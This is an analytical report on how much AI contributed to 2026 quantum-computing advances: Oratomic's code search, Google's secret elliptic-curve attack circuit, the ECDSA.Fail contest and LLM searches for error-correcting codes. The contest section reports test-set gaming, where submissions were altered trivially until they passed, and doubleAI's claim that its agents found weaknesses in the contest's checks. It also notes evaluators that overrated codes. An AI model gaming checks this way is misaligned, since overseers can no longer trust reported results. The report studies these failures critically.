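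The number of candidates matters for a similar reason. Success after 20 attempts probably reflects the model's knowledge of the subject, while success after 20,000 may owe more to the evaluator and the amount of computing used. Knowing the exact models would let other groups repeat the search and help them check whether a similar code was already in the training data.

Other teams have published this kind of information. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), a paper from IBM, describes five searches with a total of about 1,650 rounds of rewriting and 200,000 candidate codes. The team also released its source code and data. IBM also used OpenEvolve. In June, IBM Research said this was the first time, to its team's knowledge, that evolutionary AI had been used to discover quantum error-correcting codes, although TIME had reported two months earlier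 that Huang had used the same tool. IBM's researchers may not have seen the article, or may not have counted a claim without a published method.

### How far to trust the authors

The authors own shares in Oratomic, so they have a large financial interest in the design. Bluvstein and Huang work there full-time and Preskill part-time. The company, which had 14 people, launched alongside the paper, and its valuation more than tripled in the three months to October 2026, according to Dotson. In the launch statement, which appears in The Quantum Insider's *Oratomic Launches to Build Utility-scale Quantum Computers* (2026), Bluvstein listed artificial intelligence among the team's areas of expertise. He also said the founders had all thought commercially useful quantum computers were far away until their new research changed their minds. A story in which AI found an approach that experts had ruled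 out is attractive to investors.

Still, the authors have some reasons not to exaggerate AI's role. Scientists usually want credit for their own ideas, and Huang told a reporter that his team would probably have given up without a free tool that any competitor can download. Preskill, the best-known of the three, gave the most restrained account. The authors have reputations to lose, and other researchers can test the published codes.

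The Oratomic team's scientific standing is a good reason to believe them about what they saw. They know whether they used OpenEvolve and whether the algorithms improved afterwards, and they can recognise an unusual combination of ideas in their own field. The appendix also supports them, at least on the codes. Even experts would find it harder to know what would have happened without the tool. Researchers who have just seen one method succeed may underestimate how long they would have kept trying others.

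There is little independent support for the claim about AI. Ostrovsky quotes several outside experts, but they discuss the design's assumptions, the threat to encryption and the choice of hardware rather than the AI search. Google's spokesperson came closest to addressing it, saying that Google had published research on AI for quantum error correction for years and that some "newer entrants are now pursuing similar ideas". The spokesperson was disputing how original Oratomic's approach was and did not dispute that it worked.

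The testimony makes it likely that AI helped the team find codes good enough for its design, and sooner than it would have found them alone. It is less clear whether the wider field would have had to wait much longer for them. By June, IBM and at least one other group had published their own work using language models to search for codes, so other researchers would probably have tried the method on this problem within months even if Huang had not.

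## What is known about AI in Google's own result

None of Google's authors has credited AI with any part of their estimate. One of them said nobody had yet asked AI to look for improvements, and another describes the main improvement as his own discovery. Google kept the improved program secret, so other researchers could not examine it to see where the improvement came from.

### The estimate

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* describes two versions of a program for breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. The first needs up to 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the second needs up to 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Either could run on fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits. The first would take about 23 minutes and the second about 18.

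These times depend mainly on how quickly the machine's control system can read a measurement, interpret it and choose the next operation, which it has to do repeatedly. The authors assume that this takes 10 microseconds and add 50% for other delays, for a total of 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate. At that rate, 70 million gates take 17.5 minutes.

Press reports often said the attack would take nine minutes. That is the time needed once the target's public key appears, because about half of the calculation is the same for every key and an attacker could do it in advance. The time matters for Bitcoin because some owners reveal their public key only when they spend coins, and the network takes ten minutes on average to record a payment. Google's authors estimate that, when the network is not busy, a nine-minute attack has just under a 41% chance of finishing before the payment is recorded.

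### Ten times better and twenty times smaller

Quanta Magazine described Google's program as ten times as efficient as the best previous method. Babbush and Neven announced a roughly twentyfold reduction in physical qubits, which is a different measure.

The tenfold figure compares Google's program with the most efficient earlier one for breaking a single key. It is based on the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of gates, a rough measure of how much of the machine a program occupies and for how long. The white paper discusses two main competing programs, one by Litinski from 2023 and one by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher from 2026.

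| Program | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litinski | more than 2,200 | about 200 million | more than 440 billion |
| Chevignard and colleagues | 1,100 | more than 100 billion | more than 110 trillion |
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,200 | 90 million | 108 billion |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,450 | 70 million | 102 billion |

The minimum figures in the table give a gain of at least four times over Litinski, and Google's authors put the gain over the best earlier work at roughly ten times. Litinski's title gives a figure of 50 million gates, fewer than either of Google's versions, but that is the average per key when a machine breaks several keys together. Google's authors were right to use his figure of 200 million for one key, because their own totals are also for one key.

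The twentyfold figure compares Google's 500,000 physical qubits with about 9 million in Litinski's estimate. Litinski's machine was photonic, with particles of light as qubits, so the comparison also reflects a change of hardware and error correction. Google's machine stores idle logical qubits in an unusually compact form of the surface code, which Gidney and three colleagues described in 2023. The program therefore accounts for only part of the twentyfold reduction. Multiplying ten by twenty would count that part twice, because a smaller program also needs fewer physical qubits.

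### Who found the improvement

Justin Drake, an Ethereum Foundation researcher and one of the paper's nine authors, made the most direct statement about AI. "AI was not yet tasked to find optimizations," he said on 31 March, according to cryptonewz's *Bitcoin bulls scramble for post-quantum protection as Google drops bombshell paper* (2026), a copy of a CoinDesk article. He added that at least one of Google's improvements came from "a surprisingly simple observation".

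Drake joined the paper late, so he may not have seen the original work. His wording also doesn't rule out smaller kinds of help, such as a chatbot checking some algebra or writing test code, since a researcher who asked for that would not have "tasked" AI with finding optimizations.

Craig Gidney, another co-author, was in a better position to know. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, a blog post of 1 June, Gidney (2026) writes that "a year ago" he found a way to attack elliptic curves on a quantum computer with a tenth of the resources. It relied on a better method for point addition (adding two points on the curve), which uses most of the program's resources. He works on several projects at once and can take months to write up a result, which partly explains why this one appeared only in March 2026.

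Gidney does not discuss AI in the post, so he does not explicitly deny that it was used. The date does not rule out AI either, since Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also dates from 2025. But it would be strange for him to describe the discovery in the first person if a search program had made it. His account also fits that of Drake, who had a different role in the project.

An improvement of this size can be explained without AI. Gidney had already co-written the 2019 estimate for RSA and written a much lower one in 2025. Google's white paper also notes that researchers had published much more on quantum programs for RSA than on those for elliptic curves, so the elliptic-curve programs may have been further from the best possible. That would help explain why a simple observation could still save so much.

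Apart from the team's name, Google Quantum AI, the white paper mentions AI only once across its main text, acknowledgements and appendix. In a passage about high-rate codes, which might reduce the number of physical qubits further, it states that AI techniques have recently accelerated the search for better error-correcting codes. It cites a 2024 study by Olle and colleagues and a 2025 study by He and Liu, neither from Google's team. Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. Google's estimate uses the surface code, so those searches contributed nothing to it.

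Google also had a commercial reason to mention AI if it had helped, because the company sells AI and publicises its scientific uses. Babbush and Neven's announcement does not mention using AI. This is weaker evidence against AI's involvement than it would be for an ordinary paper, because the authors deliberately withheld their methods.

### The job advertisement and the reply to TIME

Ostrovsky reported that Google advertised in early March for a quantum researcher to develop AI-based "discovery pipelines", a few months after Robert Huang of Oratomic told his friend at Google about his results with AI. Huang worked at Google Quantum AI until 2026.

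The advertisement shows that Google wanted to use AI for this kind of research, but it appeared less than a month before the paper and about nine months after Gidney's discovery, so whoever got the job could hardly have contributed to either. Google may already have had people doing similar work, since companies also advertise to expand existing teams. But the advertisement sought someone to develop such pipelines, which fits Drake's "not yet" at least as well. It is also unclear whether Huang's conversation had anything to do with the advertisement, because Ostrovsky gives the order of events but no evidence that one led to the other.

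In its reply to TIME, Google pointed to its years of research on AI for quantum error correction but did not claim that AI had helped with this paper. Better error correction would not reduce the number of Toffoli gates in the program. One of Google's AI decoders might help a real machine react within 10 microseconds, but that figure comes from a 2019 paper by Gidney and Austin Fowler, not from a new AI system.

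### Why Google hid the circuits

A quantum circuit is the full list of operations that a quantum program performs. Google's team had published its circuits for breaking RSA, and Gidney says he meant to publish the new ones too but met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". He does not say from whom. Babbush and Neven say that Google consulted the US government before releasing the paper.

The argument for secrecy was that a code-breaking machine might arrive before everyone had replaced vulnerable encryption. Gidney thinks such a machine is unlikely to arrive within years but puts the chance above 10%. Some companies, especially hardware makers, could need longer than that to switch. If the machine came first, publishing a detailed circuit might help attackers more than defenders.

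Saying nothing was also risky, because people who overestimate the size of the machine needed may delay protecting themselves. But cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, and the authors worried that publishing the numbers without evidence could damage it, as a real attack would.

As a compromise, Google used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone holds a result with stated properties without revealing the result. Google wrote a checking program that runs the secret circuit on 9,024 test cases and counts its qubits and gates. A cryptographic tool then produces a short certificate showing that the checking program ran and the circuit passed. Anyone can verify the certificate without seeing the circuit.

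The test cases are calculated from the circuit itself, which makes it impractical for Google to choose easy ones. If the circuit gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be less than one in 10³⁹. Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the results are wrong.

The certificate covers only point addition. It shows that Google has a circuit for this operation with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. The full program repeats the operation a few dozen times, and the paper explains how the gate counts for one addition lead to totals of 90 million and 70 million.

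The proof does not cover the figure of 500,000 physical qubits or the running times. Other experts can judge the assumptions behind these numbers, but without the circuit they cannot work out their own chip layout, look for wasted steps, or compare the circuit with older designs to see which ideas were new.

The proof also does not show how Google found the circuit, since the proof would be equally valid whether or not AI helped. Even publishing the circuit might not show whether AI was involved, although experts could then judge whether it looked like a natural extension of Gidney's earlier work.

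### The flaw and the independent match

The first version of the proof could be forged. On 17 April the security firm Trail of Bits announced, in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, that it had exploited mistakes in Google's checking software to forge a certificate for a circuit with fewer qubits than either of Google's and no Toffoli gates. Google's original verification software accepted the certificate.

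Trail of Bits could have made the certificate show any gate count. Anyone in the field would have known that a result with no Toffoli gates was false, but a modest improvement on Google's figures would have been much harder to dismiss. Until Google fixed the software, a valid certificate did not prove that a circuit existed, and readers also had to trust the team. Google has since corrected the proof, and its paper thanks Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits for finding the problem. Trail of Bits says the flaw did not affect Google's scientific claims.

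On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria who co-wrote the 1,100-qubit program, published a preprint that gave those claims stronger support. It describes circuits with similar resource requirements. Gidney congratulated him on being the first to match Google's result and said that he had slightly reduced the number of Toffoli gates. Other researchers can check Schrottenloher's published construction without relying on Google's software.

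Gidney says that Schrottenloher worked out the main ideas from papers that Google's team had already published. The details differ, but the key ideas are the same. Another specialist could therefore reach the improvement from the published literature in about two months, which makes it easier to believe that Gidney found it without an AI search. This does not prove it, because Schrottenloher knew that a solution existed and roughly how large it was. Gidney also doesn't say whether Schrottenloher used AI.

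### Whether secrecy was worth it

Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to use zero-knowledge proofs in the same way. Drake went further, telling people to assume that the best algorithms would be "censored" from then on. The white paper compares the policy with ordinary computer security, where researchers often withhold the details of a flaw until those responsible have had time to fix it. Replacing a cryptocurrency's encryption takes years rather than the usual few months, which the authors thought justified withholding the circuits.

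Outside experts found it hard to judge Google's decision to withhold the circuit. The white paper notes that Aaronson had recently argued at different times for total secrecy and for full openness. Trail of Bits said that without knowing what was in the circuit, it could not tell whether the decision was justified.

By June, Gidney had turned against the policy. He had liked the idea of publishing a zero-knowledge proof but had not expected the secret to last the year, partly because anyone could read the team's earlier papers. He now thinks researchers should "just publish openly". He argues that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find, and that criminals or hostile governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the details.

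The quick match supports Gidney on this circuit, which seems to have stayed secret for only two months. It is weaker evidence about secrecy in general, because a result that relied less on earlier papers might have taken much longer to reproduce. Gidney's other objection is that announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, and he thinks the number working on it could easily grow a hundredfold in a field as small as quantum computing. His example is a public contest to design point-addition circuits, which others were setting up as a direct result of Google's paper.

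## AI agents in the public contest after Google's paper

The contest Gidney mentioned, ECDSA.Fail, opened on 30 May 2026, two days before Schrottenloher published his matching circuits. ECDSA is the elliptic-curve signature scheme that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Entrants competed to design the most efficient circuit for one part of Shor's algorithm. They could work by hand or use AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code and act on the results. The contest kept a public record, so there is much more evidence about AI's part in it than about its part in the Oratomic or Google papers.

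Eigen Labs, a company that develops software for Ethereum, ran the contest. Three of its staff organised it with Justin Drake, who co-wrote Google's paper. Most of the evidence comes from *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), a paper by Long, Pender and colleagues. Its authors include all four organisers and many contestants, so they had an interest in presenting the contest as a success. But they published the circuits and the submission history, and Gidney and his Google colleague Tanuj Khattar reviewed drafts of the paper.

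### The task and the evaluator

Contestants worked on circuits for point addition, the operation that Shor's algorithm repeats a few dozen times to break an elliptic-curve key. They aimed for a low score, which was the circuit's peak number of logical qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates it performed.

An automatic evaluator ran each circuit on 9,024 test cases calculated from the circuit, as Google had done for its zero-knowledge proof. It checked that the answers were right and that every temporary qubit had returned to zero. It also checked for unwanted changes in phase, a property of the quantum state that does not show up in the answer but can spoil the rest of Shor's algorithm.

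As in the OpenEvolve searches, such a test suits AI because it rejects most bad candidates without taking up an expert's time. Many quantum programs are much harder to check. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* that testing a general quantum circuit on an ordinary computer can require exponentially large computing resources. The contest avoided this problem by allowing only operations that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently.

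Gu and colleagues found separate evidence that language models do well when a good evaluator scores their work. They had models propose circuits for eight tasks in areas such as chemistry, optimisation and number theory, and an independent program checked and scored the results. In seven tasks, the new circuits used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best earlier ones, and in the eighth they offered a better trade-off between the two. Gu and Kemeny both have ties to Anthropic, which sells language models.

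### How far the score fell

By 26 July, the best score had fallen 86.1%, from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion. More than 100 people had contributed, and the contest had accepted 412 of 826 submissions.

| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest's starting circuit | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
| Google, fewer gates | up to 1,425 | up to 2.1 million | 2.993 billion |
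| Best contest score on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.496 billion |
| Later public submission | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.259 billion |
| doubleAI (company claim) | 1,205 | 0.99 million | 1.20 billion |

Long and colleagues ended their main analysis on 26 July because an accepted circuit had just brought the score below half of Google's for the first time, by a margin of less than 0.1%. The round figure of 50% therefore reflects their choice of date, and the score kept falling afterwards.

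The lowest score in the table comes from doubleAI, whose WarpSpeed system designed the circuit, according to Quantum Zeitgeist. The company released a zero-knowledge proof but kept the circuit secret. It said its gain was hundreds of times larger than the contest's median improvement over the previous month, about 0.05%. That comparison is flattering because most accepted changes were tiny and a few large ones accounted for much of the progress. The later public submission in the table was 15.9% below the July record.

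A separate track rewarded circuits with as few logical qubits as possible, however many gates they used. The record was 825 qubits on 26 July and later fell to 813. The 825-qubit circuit needs about 489 million Toffoli gates for one addition, more than 370 times as many as the circuit with the best score. A result from October may matter more for the size of a real machine. In *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, Ivezic (2026) reported an 893-qubit circuit that stayed within Google's published gate limit. Google's smaller circuit uses up to 1,175 qubits.

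### Why the comparison with Google is inexact

The contest set an easier task than Google's circuit performs. In the contest, one of the two points is an ordinary known value. In Google's program, the quantum computer selects that point from a table during the calculation, so the point can be in a combination of many values at once. Long and colleagues adapted the best July circuit to do this as well. The new version has 1,162 logical qubits and about 1.68 million Toffoli gates, which gives a score of about 1.96 billion, about a third below Google's rather than half.

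Contest circuits could also fail more often than Schrottenloher's. The best July circuit passed all 9,024 official tests but failed on 0.192% of 100,000 independent cases, or about one in 520. Schrottenloher reports a failure rate of at most about one in 10,000 for his circuits. A circuit with the July circuit's failure rate would pass 9,024 randomly chosen tests only about once in 34 million attempts. However, contestants could get a new set of tests by making a trivial change to a circuit, and repeat this until it passed.

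Long and colleagues reviewed 400 accepted changes and report that 19 were mainly searches for a more favourable set of tests. About half of the changes they audited combined such a search with a real change to the circuit. Ivezic (2026) gave the contest's rules too much credit in *Why the Quantum Attack on ECC Keeps Getting Cheaper, and Where It Stops* by writing that they reject "accounting tricks". doubleAI also says its agents found weaknesses in the contest's checks.

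The extra failures probably don't cancel the gain. If failed calculations only had to be repeated, the failures would add about 0.2% to the resources needed for one addition and about 5% to those needed for an attack that uses 28. But Long and colleagues have not confirmed that failures would have such a simple effect in a full quantum calculation. Some designs also use many more additions. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) describes one that needs more than a thousand to recover a key, spread over many separate runs, and argues that such a design has to limit the effect of these failures for every input.

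*Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the contest's authors, describes a more reliable circuit that they tested later. The circuit has 1,419 logical qubits and 1.356 million Toffoli gates, and it had no failures in a fresh set of 100,000 cases. The team could still identify valid inputs that exceed its limits.

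The counting rules differ too. The contest measured its circuits exactly, whereas Google published upper limits, so Google's real totals may be somewhat lower. The score also doesn't reflect how many gates a machine can perform at the same time, so two circuits with equal scores could take very different times to run on a design like Oratomic's ten-day machine.

For these reasons, Long and colleagues do not claim that their circuits are strictly better than Google's. They also had not assembled the additions into a complete version of Shor's algorithm and tested it. Nobody broke an encryption key in the contest, and no existing machine could run the circuits. Ivezic puts the record for verified logical qubits at about 96, set by the company QuEra in January 2026.

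### What the agents contributed

The 86.1% fall in the score overstates what the contest added, because the starting circuit was much worse than the best known ones. The score fell by a factor of 7.2, but the first factor of 3.6 only matched Google's score. Schrottenloher's published circuits scored almost the same as Google's, so contestants could reach that level by following his paper. By 26 July the contest had improved on that level by a factor of two, or about 1.5 on Google's version of the task, with both agents and people contributing.

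Most of this gain came from using fewer gates. The best July circuit used only 24 fewer logical qubits than the smaller of Google's two circuits, but fewer than half as many Toffoli gates. It would therefore reduce the time an attack takes much more than the size of the quantum computer needed.

People supplied the idea behind much of the early progress. Google researchers had published it in October 2025 for a different problem, and Schrottenloher worked out how to apply it to elliptic curves. Contestants' agents could have read the Google paper, but there is no record of any of them making the connection before he did. This is only weak evidence of a limit on AI's abilities, because the contest was a few days old and had few participants. After Schrottenloher's paper came out, agents quickly built and refined circuits based on it.

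Much of their later work was refinement. Of the 400 accepted changes that Long and colleagues classified, 244 mainly removed unnecessary operations, and only two mainly replaced one algorithm with another. Ivezic described this work as "known ideas being squeezed for their last few percent". His description fits most of the accepted changes, but the rare larger ones had a disproportionate effect on the score.

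The public submission that reached 1.259 billion is the best evidence that agents did more than refine existing circuits. According to Long and colleagues, it came from work in which agents helped combine two earlier ideas into a different kind of circuit. They do not call this an independent invention by AI, because people set the goals and reviewed the results.

doubleAI makes a stronger claim. It says that the two researchers on its project lacked deep expertise in quantum computing and relied on the AI to do the work. If so, AI replaced a good deal of specialist knowledge, though the team could also study the contest's published circuits. Outsiders cannot tell how much its design owes to them while the circuit is secret.

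Long and colleagues conclude that agents "complemented human judgment". They write in the companion paper that human research "remained essential" and that the record "does not isolate an agent advantage". Contestants chose their own tools, starting points and budgets, and nobody recorded all the failed attempts.

The size of the crowd also makes it hard to tell how much AI contributed. Individuals or small teams had designed most earlier circuits of this kind, whereas more than 100 people worked on this one, shared their results and built on one another's circuits. Several times when progress stalled, a different person made the next advance. A crowd without AI might also have made rapid progress, although it might have been smaller, since agents let non-specialists take part.

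Circuits were also improving quickly outside the contest. *ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (2026) reports that a team from four Chinese institutions cut its own circuit from 1,333 logical qubits to 835 in just over three months. Unless that team also relied heavily on AI, its progress suggests that circuits would have improved greatly in 2026 even without AI.

### A comparison that could isolate the effect of AI

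A randomised experiment could separate the effect of agents from the effect of a larger crowd. For example, researchers could recruit 60 people with similar experience and assign them at random to 20 teams of three. Ten teams would use AI agents, and the rest would use ordinary software, including conventional automatic search. Every team would have the same starting circuit, evaluator, deadline and budget, so teams without agents could spend the money that others spent on agents on more computing time.

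The teams would have to work separately, because teams without agents could copy the others' findings from a public leaderboard. At the end, the researchers would test every circuit on new cases that no team could choose. They would also record how long each team took to reach a fixed score. If teams with agents typically took two weeks and the others eight, agents would have made the work about four times faster under those conditions.

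Each side needs several teams, because a single good idea could decide a contest between only two teams. The researchers could also add teams of agents with no human guidance, to measure how much the people contribute.

The task should be new, because the contest's circuits may be in recent language models' training data. It could use circuits for chemistry or optimisation, like some of those Gu and colleagues studied, which would answer the question about AI without making encryption easier to attack.

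### The argument over running it in public

The contest published every accepted improvement, whereas Google had not published its circuits. The contest's GitHub account, ecdsafail, describes the project as "a collaborative effort to build the leanest circuit that breaks ECDSA".

The case for openness is that defenders can plan better with up-to-date estimates, and other researchers can check a published circuit directly. Gidney has long published such work because he considers knowing what resources an attack requires "crucial to making informed decisions about defense". Contestants also used widely available AI models, so a capable government could probably run a similar search in private.

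On the other hand, the contest publishes both the estimates and the circuits, although defenders mostly need just the estimates, while an attacker needs both. It also attracts more people to the problem and lets them build on each improvement. The circuits are harmless while no machine can run them, but anyone who builds a suitable machine in the 2030s will be able to download them.

doubleAI chose secrecy. It did not submit its circuit because the contest would have made it public immediately, though a company also has commercial reasons to keep a design to itself. The secrecy seems to have protected little. The best public score was about 1.49 billion when doubleAI announced its result, and contestants soon brought it to within about 5% of the company's figure.

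In their paper's section on safety and responsible framing, Long and colleagues stress that they have not produced a working attack or a complete estimate of the resources one would need. Their figures leave out physical error correction and the work of fitting the circuits to real hardware. One sentence gives their reasons for publishing: reproducible research, better risk assessment and a timely move to post-quantum cryptography. They do not discuss what an attacker might gain, which is a serious omission given that Google had withheld its own circuits to avoid helping attackers and Drake is an author of both papers.

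Publishing these circuits seems better than keeping them secret. Schrottenloher's design was already public, and the main obstacle for an attacker is the lack of a quantum computer that can run them. That argument will weaken as hardware improves, and it would not justify publishing a much larger advance that nobody else was close to finding.

The same kind of contest can also be used for defence. In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation announced one in *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration*. Entrants use AI agents to prove a stronger mathematical security guarantee for technology meant to protect Ethereum against quantum computers, and a computer checks each proof.

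## AI searches for error-correcting codes and fault-tolerant circuits

Several other groups have published AI searches for quantum codes. In the most careful comparison, the best language model scored about twice as high as ordinary search methods. This result makes it more plausible that AI helped Huang's team find codes it would otherwise have missed. But these searches covered much smaller codes than Oratomic's, and their clearest improvements on published codes were modest.

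### What makes a code good

Researchers usually describe a code by how many data qubits it uses, how many logical qubits it stores, and its distance. According to IBM Research's *Can LLMs discover quantum error correction codes?*, IBM plans to build its error-corrected computers with a code that uses 144 data qubits to store 12 logical qubits, with a distance of 12. It is nicknamed the gross code because a gross is 144.

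A distance of 12 means that no combination of 11 errors can corrupt the data undetected, and a good decoder can correct any five. Six errors might produce the same check results as a different set of six, so the decoder could choose the wrong correction.

A common score multiplies the number of logical qubits by the square of the distance and divides by the number of data qubits. The gross code scores 12. A surface code with the same distance also uses 144 data qubits but stores only one logical qubit, so it scores 1. The score is therefore roughly how many times as many data qubits surface codes of equal distance would need to store the same number of logical qubits.

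The score doesn't measure how complicated the error checks are. Each check in the gross code involves six data qubits. Every additional qubit in a check requires another two-qubit operation, which can introduce an error. Improving one of these properties usually makes another worse, so no single code is best for every machine.

### Why researchers need to search

The gross code belongs to a family of codes, each defined by a pair of three-term algebraic expressions. One arrangement of 360 data qubits allows about 900 billion pairs. Many pairs give equivalent codes, but IBM's researchers took about ten minutes to calculate a single code's distance exactly. At that rate, one computer would need about 17 million years to check every pair. Changing one term can also turn an excellent code into a useless one, so a search can't rely on small changes to improve a code steadily.

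Earlier AI searches used reinforcement learning. In 2024 Olle and colleagues used it to design codes together with their encoding circuits, and in 2025 He and Liu used it to find codes with simpler checks. *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution*, by Zidu Liu and Florian Marquardt of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, points out that such methods work on individual codes of a fixed size and do not produce structured families that extend to large blocks. Language models can instead rewrite the programs that generate codes, so one good rule for choosing terms may work at several sizes.

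### IBM's 465 candidates

The IBM search described in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* took about 140 hours of computing and cost about $400 in language-model fees. It covered codes with up to 360 data qubits and produced 465 distinct candidates. Of these, 97 have separate checks for the two basic types of error, and 368 have checks that mix them. For 117 of the mixed codes, the team could establish only an upper limit on the distance.

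None of the new codes is known to beat the best earlier score for its size, apart from codes that merely join smaller ones together. With 288 data qubits, for example, the best new code scores 11.1, compared with 13.5 for a published one. One new code stores 50 logical qubits, more than the previous record of 16 for this family, but IBM Research acknowledges that the code's low distance limits its usefulness.

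In the first three of the search's five runs, the evaluator estimated each code's distance by using a decoder to look for small combinations of errors that would escape detection. If the decoder misses the smallest combination, the estimate is too high. For one code the estimate was as high as 24, but the true distance was 2, so the code cannot correct even a single error.

A search that rewards such estimates will select codes that the evaluator overrates, much as some contestants in ECDSA.Fail looked for favourable test cases. IBM's search initially settled on codes built from two identical expressions, which can store many logical qubits but always have a distance of 2. The team later added an exact distance calculation for the most promising candidates. Another test showed that one seemingly impressive code, with 24 logical qubits and a distance of 12, was just two copies of the gross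 code side by side.

IBM's comparison with a conventional method is hard to interpret. A genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to programs and keeps the best, found codes that stored more logical qubits than the language models' codes, and it used 14,000 evaluations rather than 213,000. But all of its codes had a distance of 2 or less. The team had given the genetic algorithm no feedback about distance, so its search did not favor codes with a higher one.

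### Language models against ordinary search

Liu and Marquardt ran a fairer comparison on the same broad family of codes as Oratomic's new codes. They gave every method the same starting programs, the same evaluator and the same limit of 500 steps, with 60 candidate codes at each step. The codes had fewer than 600 data qubits, and each check involved at most 12 of them. They divided the codes into ten groups by encoding rate and added up the best program's score in each group.

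| Search method | Runs | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 5 | 135 to 159 |
| Hill climbing | 5 | 194 to 233 |
| GPT-6 Luna, low effort | 1 | 231 |
| GPT-6 Luna, extra-high effort | 1 | 317 |
| GPT-6 Sol, high effort | 1 | 367 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high effort | 1 | 482 |

Hill climbing makes small changes to the best code found so far. The best language model scored more than twice as high as the best hill-climbing run, but the cheapest configuration did no better than hill climbing, so the choice of model matters a lot. The Oratomic team has not said which models it used.

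The methods took the same number of steps but used very different amounts of computing. Many of the programs GPT-6.1 Sol wrote ran their own searches, and together they used 59 processor-hours, compared with less than a tenth of an hour for hill climbing. Extra computing probably doesn't explain the whole difference in scores, because GPT-6 Sol's programs ran for only 7 hours and still scored 367. A stronger test would give hill climbing the same 59 hours and run each language model several times.

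Part of the winning score also depends on uncertain code distances. In the group with the lowest encoding rate, the team could not certify the distances of the two leading codes, and a longer search lowered one estimate from 48 to 42. Without this group, the best model's lead over hill climbing shrinks only slightly, from a factor of 2.1 to 1.9.

The team repeated the comparison with a different evaluator, which simulated how often each code would lose its data. On average, the error rates of GPT-6.1 Sol's codes were about a third of those from the best hill-climbing run. GPT-6 Luna did about as well as hill climbing on this test.

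The improvement over published codes was smaller than that over hill climbing. The best new code with a certified distance has 585 data qubits, 121 logical qubits and a distance of 24, for a score of 119. Liu and Marquardt know of no published code from this family that matches it within the same limits on size and checks. Codes from two other constructions score higher at some encoding rates.

They also searched for codes whose checks involve at most nine qubits, and found one with 585 data qubits, 117 logical qubits and a distance of 20. It scores 80, compared with 64.8 for a code in a July paper whose authors include Cain, Xu and Huang of the Oratomic team. But two slightly larger published codes, with 625 and 630 data qubits, would also score 80 if their estimated distances are right. All three use five data qubits per logical qubit, so the code from the AI search is about 6% smaller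 than the 625-qubit code but stores data no more densely.

### When a high score is misleading

A code's distance describes its worst case, but how well it works in a real machine depends mostly on the most common errors. In Liu and Marquardt's simulations, a code with a distance of 12 lost data less often than their record code, which had a distance of 24 and was almost the same size.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) designed the search in *OmniQEC* around this problem. A fast loop scores hundreds of candidate codes, taking seconds for each. A slow loop then builds error-checking circuits for the best ones and simulates them with noise, which takes minutes to hours per code. The language model receives both sets of results before it proposes new codes.

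The fast scores were misleading on their own. Without the slow loop, all three language models the team tested produced worse codes than they did with no feedback at all. With GPT-5.5, error rates were about ten times higher when the model received only the fast scores than when it received no feedback.

In simulations, Yan and colleagues' codes had lower error rates than a published 144-qubit design while using only 98 qubits, and lower rates than the 288-qubit version of the gross code while using 240, counting the qubits that carry out the checks. This main result is less impressive than it first appears, because the team measured errors per logical qubit, which doesn't reflect how many logical qubits each code stores. One of the featured codes stores 4 logical qubits in 48 data qubits, whereas the smaller published design stores 12 in 72. Storing 12 with the new code would take three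 blocks and 144 data qubits, twice as many as the published design.

The same choice may partly explain why the usual score and the simulated error rates disagreed so often, since the usual score does rise with the number of logical qubits. The codes could still suit a small machine that needs only a few very reliable logical qubits. Their distances are estimates. The main comparisons were between versions of the team's own system, so the study does not show how well a conventional search would have done.

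All three groups tested their codes only in simulation, and some of the codes may not suit any real machine. IBM's simulations assumed perfect error checks, and nobody has yet worked out fault-tolerant circuits for checking its 368 mixed codes. Liu and Marquardt simulated imperfect checks but left out errors in idle qubits. Their record code needs 16 layers of two-qubit operations for each round of checks, so some qubits may be idle for a long time. Their evaluator also did not account for the distance between qubits, which would affect the cycle time of a neutral-atom machine.

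### Circuits that contain their own errors

A quantum computer also needs circuits that prepare logical qubits and calculate with them. In a fault-tolerant circuit, a single fault cannot spread into an error too large for the code to correct. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, Lahiri and Marquardt (2026) had language models write programs that generate such circuits. The models could test and revise a circuit before submitting it.

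The evaluator was unusually strong. It traced each possible fault to the end of the circuit, alone and in every combination up to the number of faults the code should be able to correct. The results are therefore exact for the types of fault it considered, rather than extrapolated from simulations.

Some of the new circuits were much shorter than published ones. For a surface code with 25 data qubits, the AI found a circuit that prepares a logical qubit in 9 layers of operations, compared with 16 for a circuit found by reinforcement learning. For an operation between two logical qubits, each stored in five physical qubits, the AI's circuit used 16 layers rather than 84, though the older design stops for error correction partway through, which accounts for some of the difference. In another case, the AI reduced the layers from 18 to 14 but increased the two-qubit operations from 19 to 28,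 which could make the circuit worse on hardware where those operations cause most of the errors.

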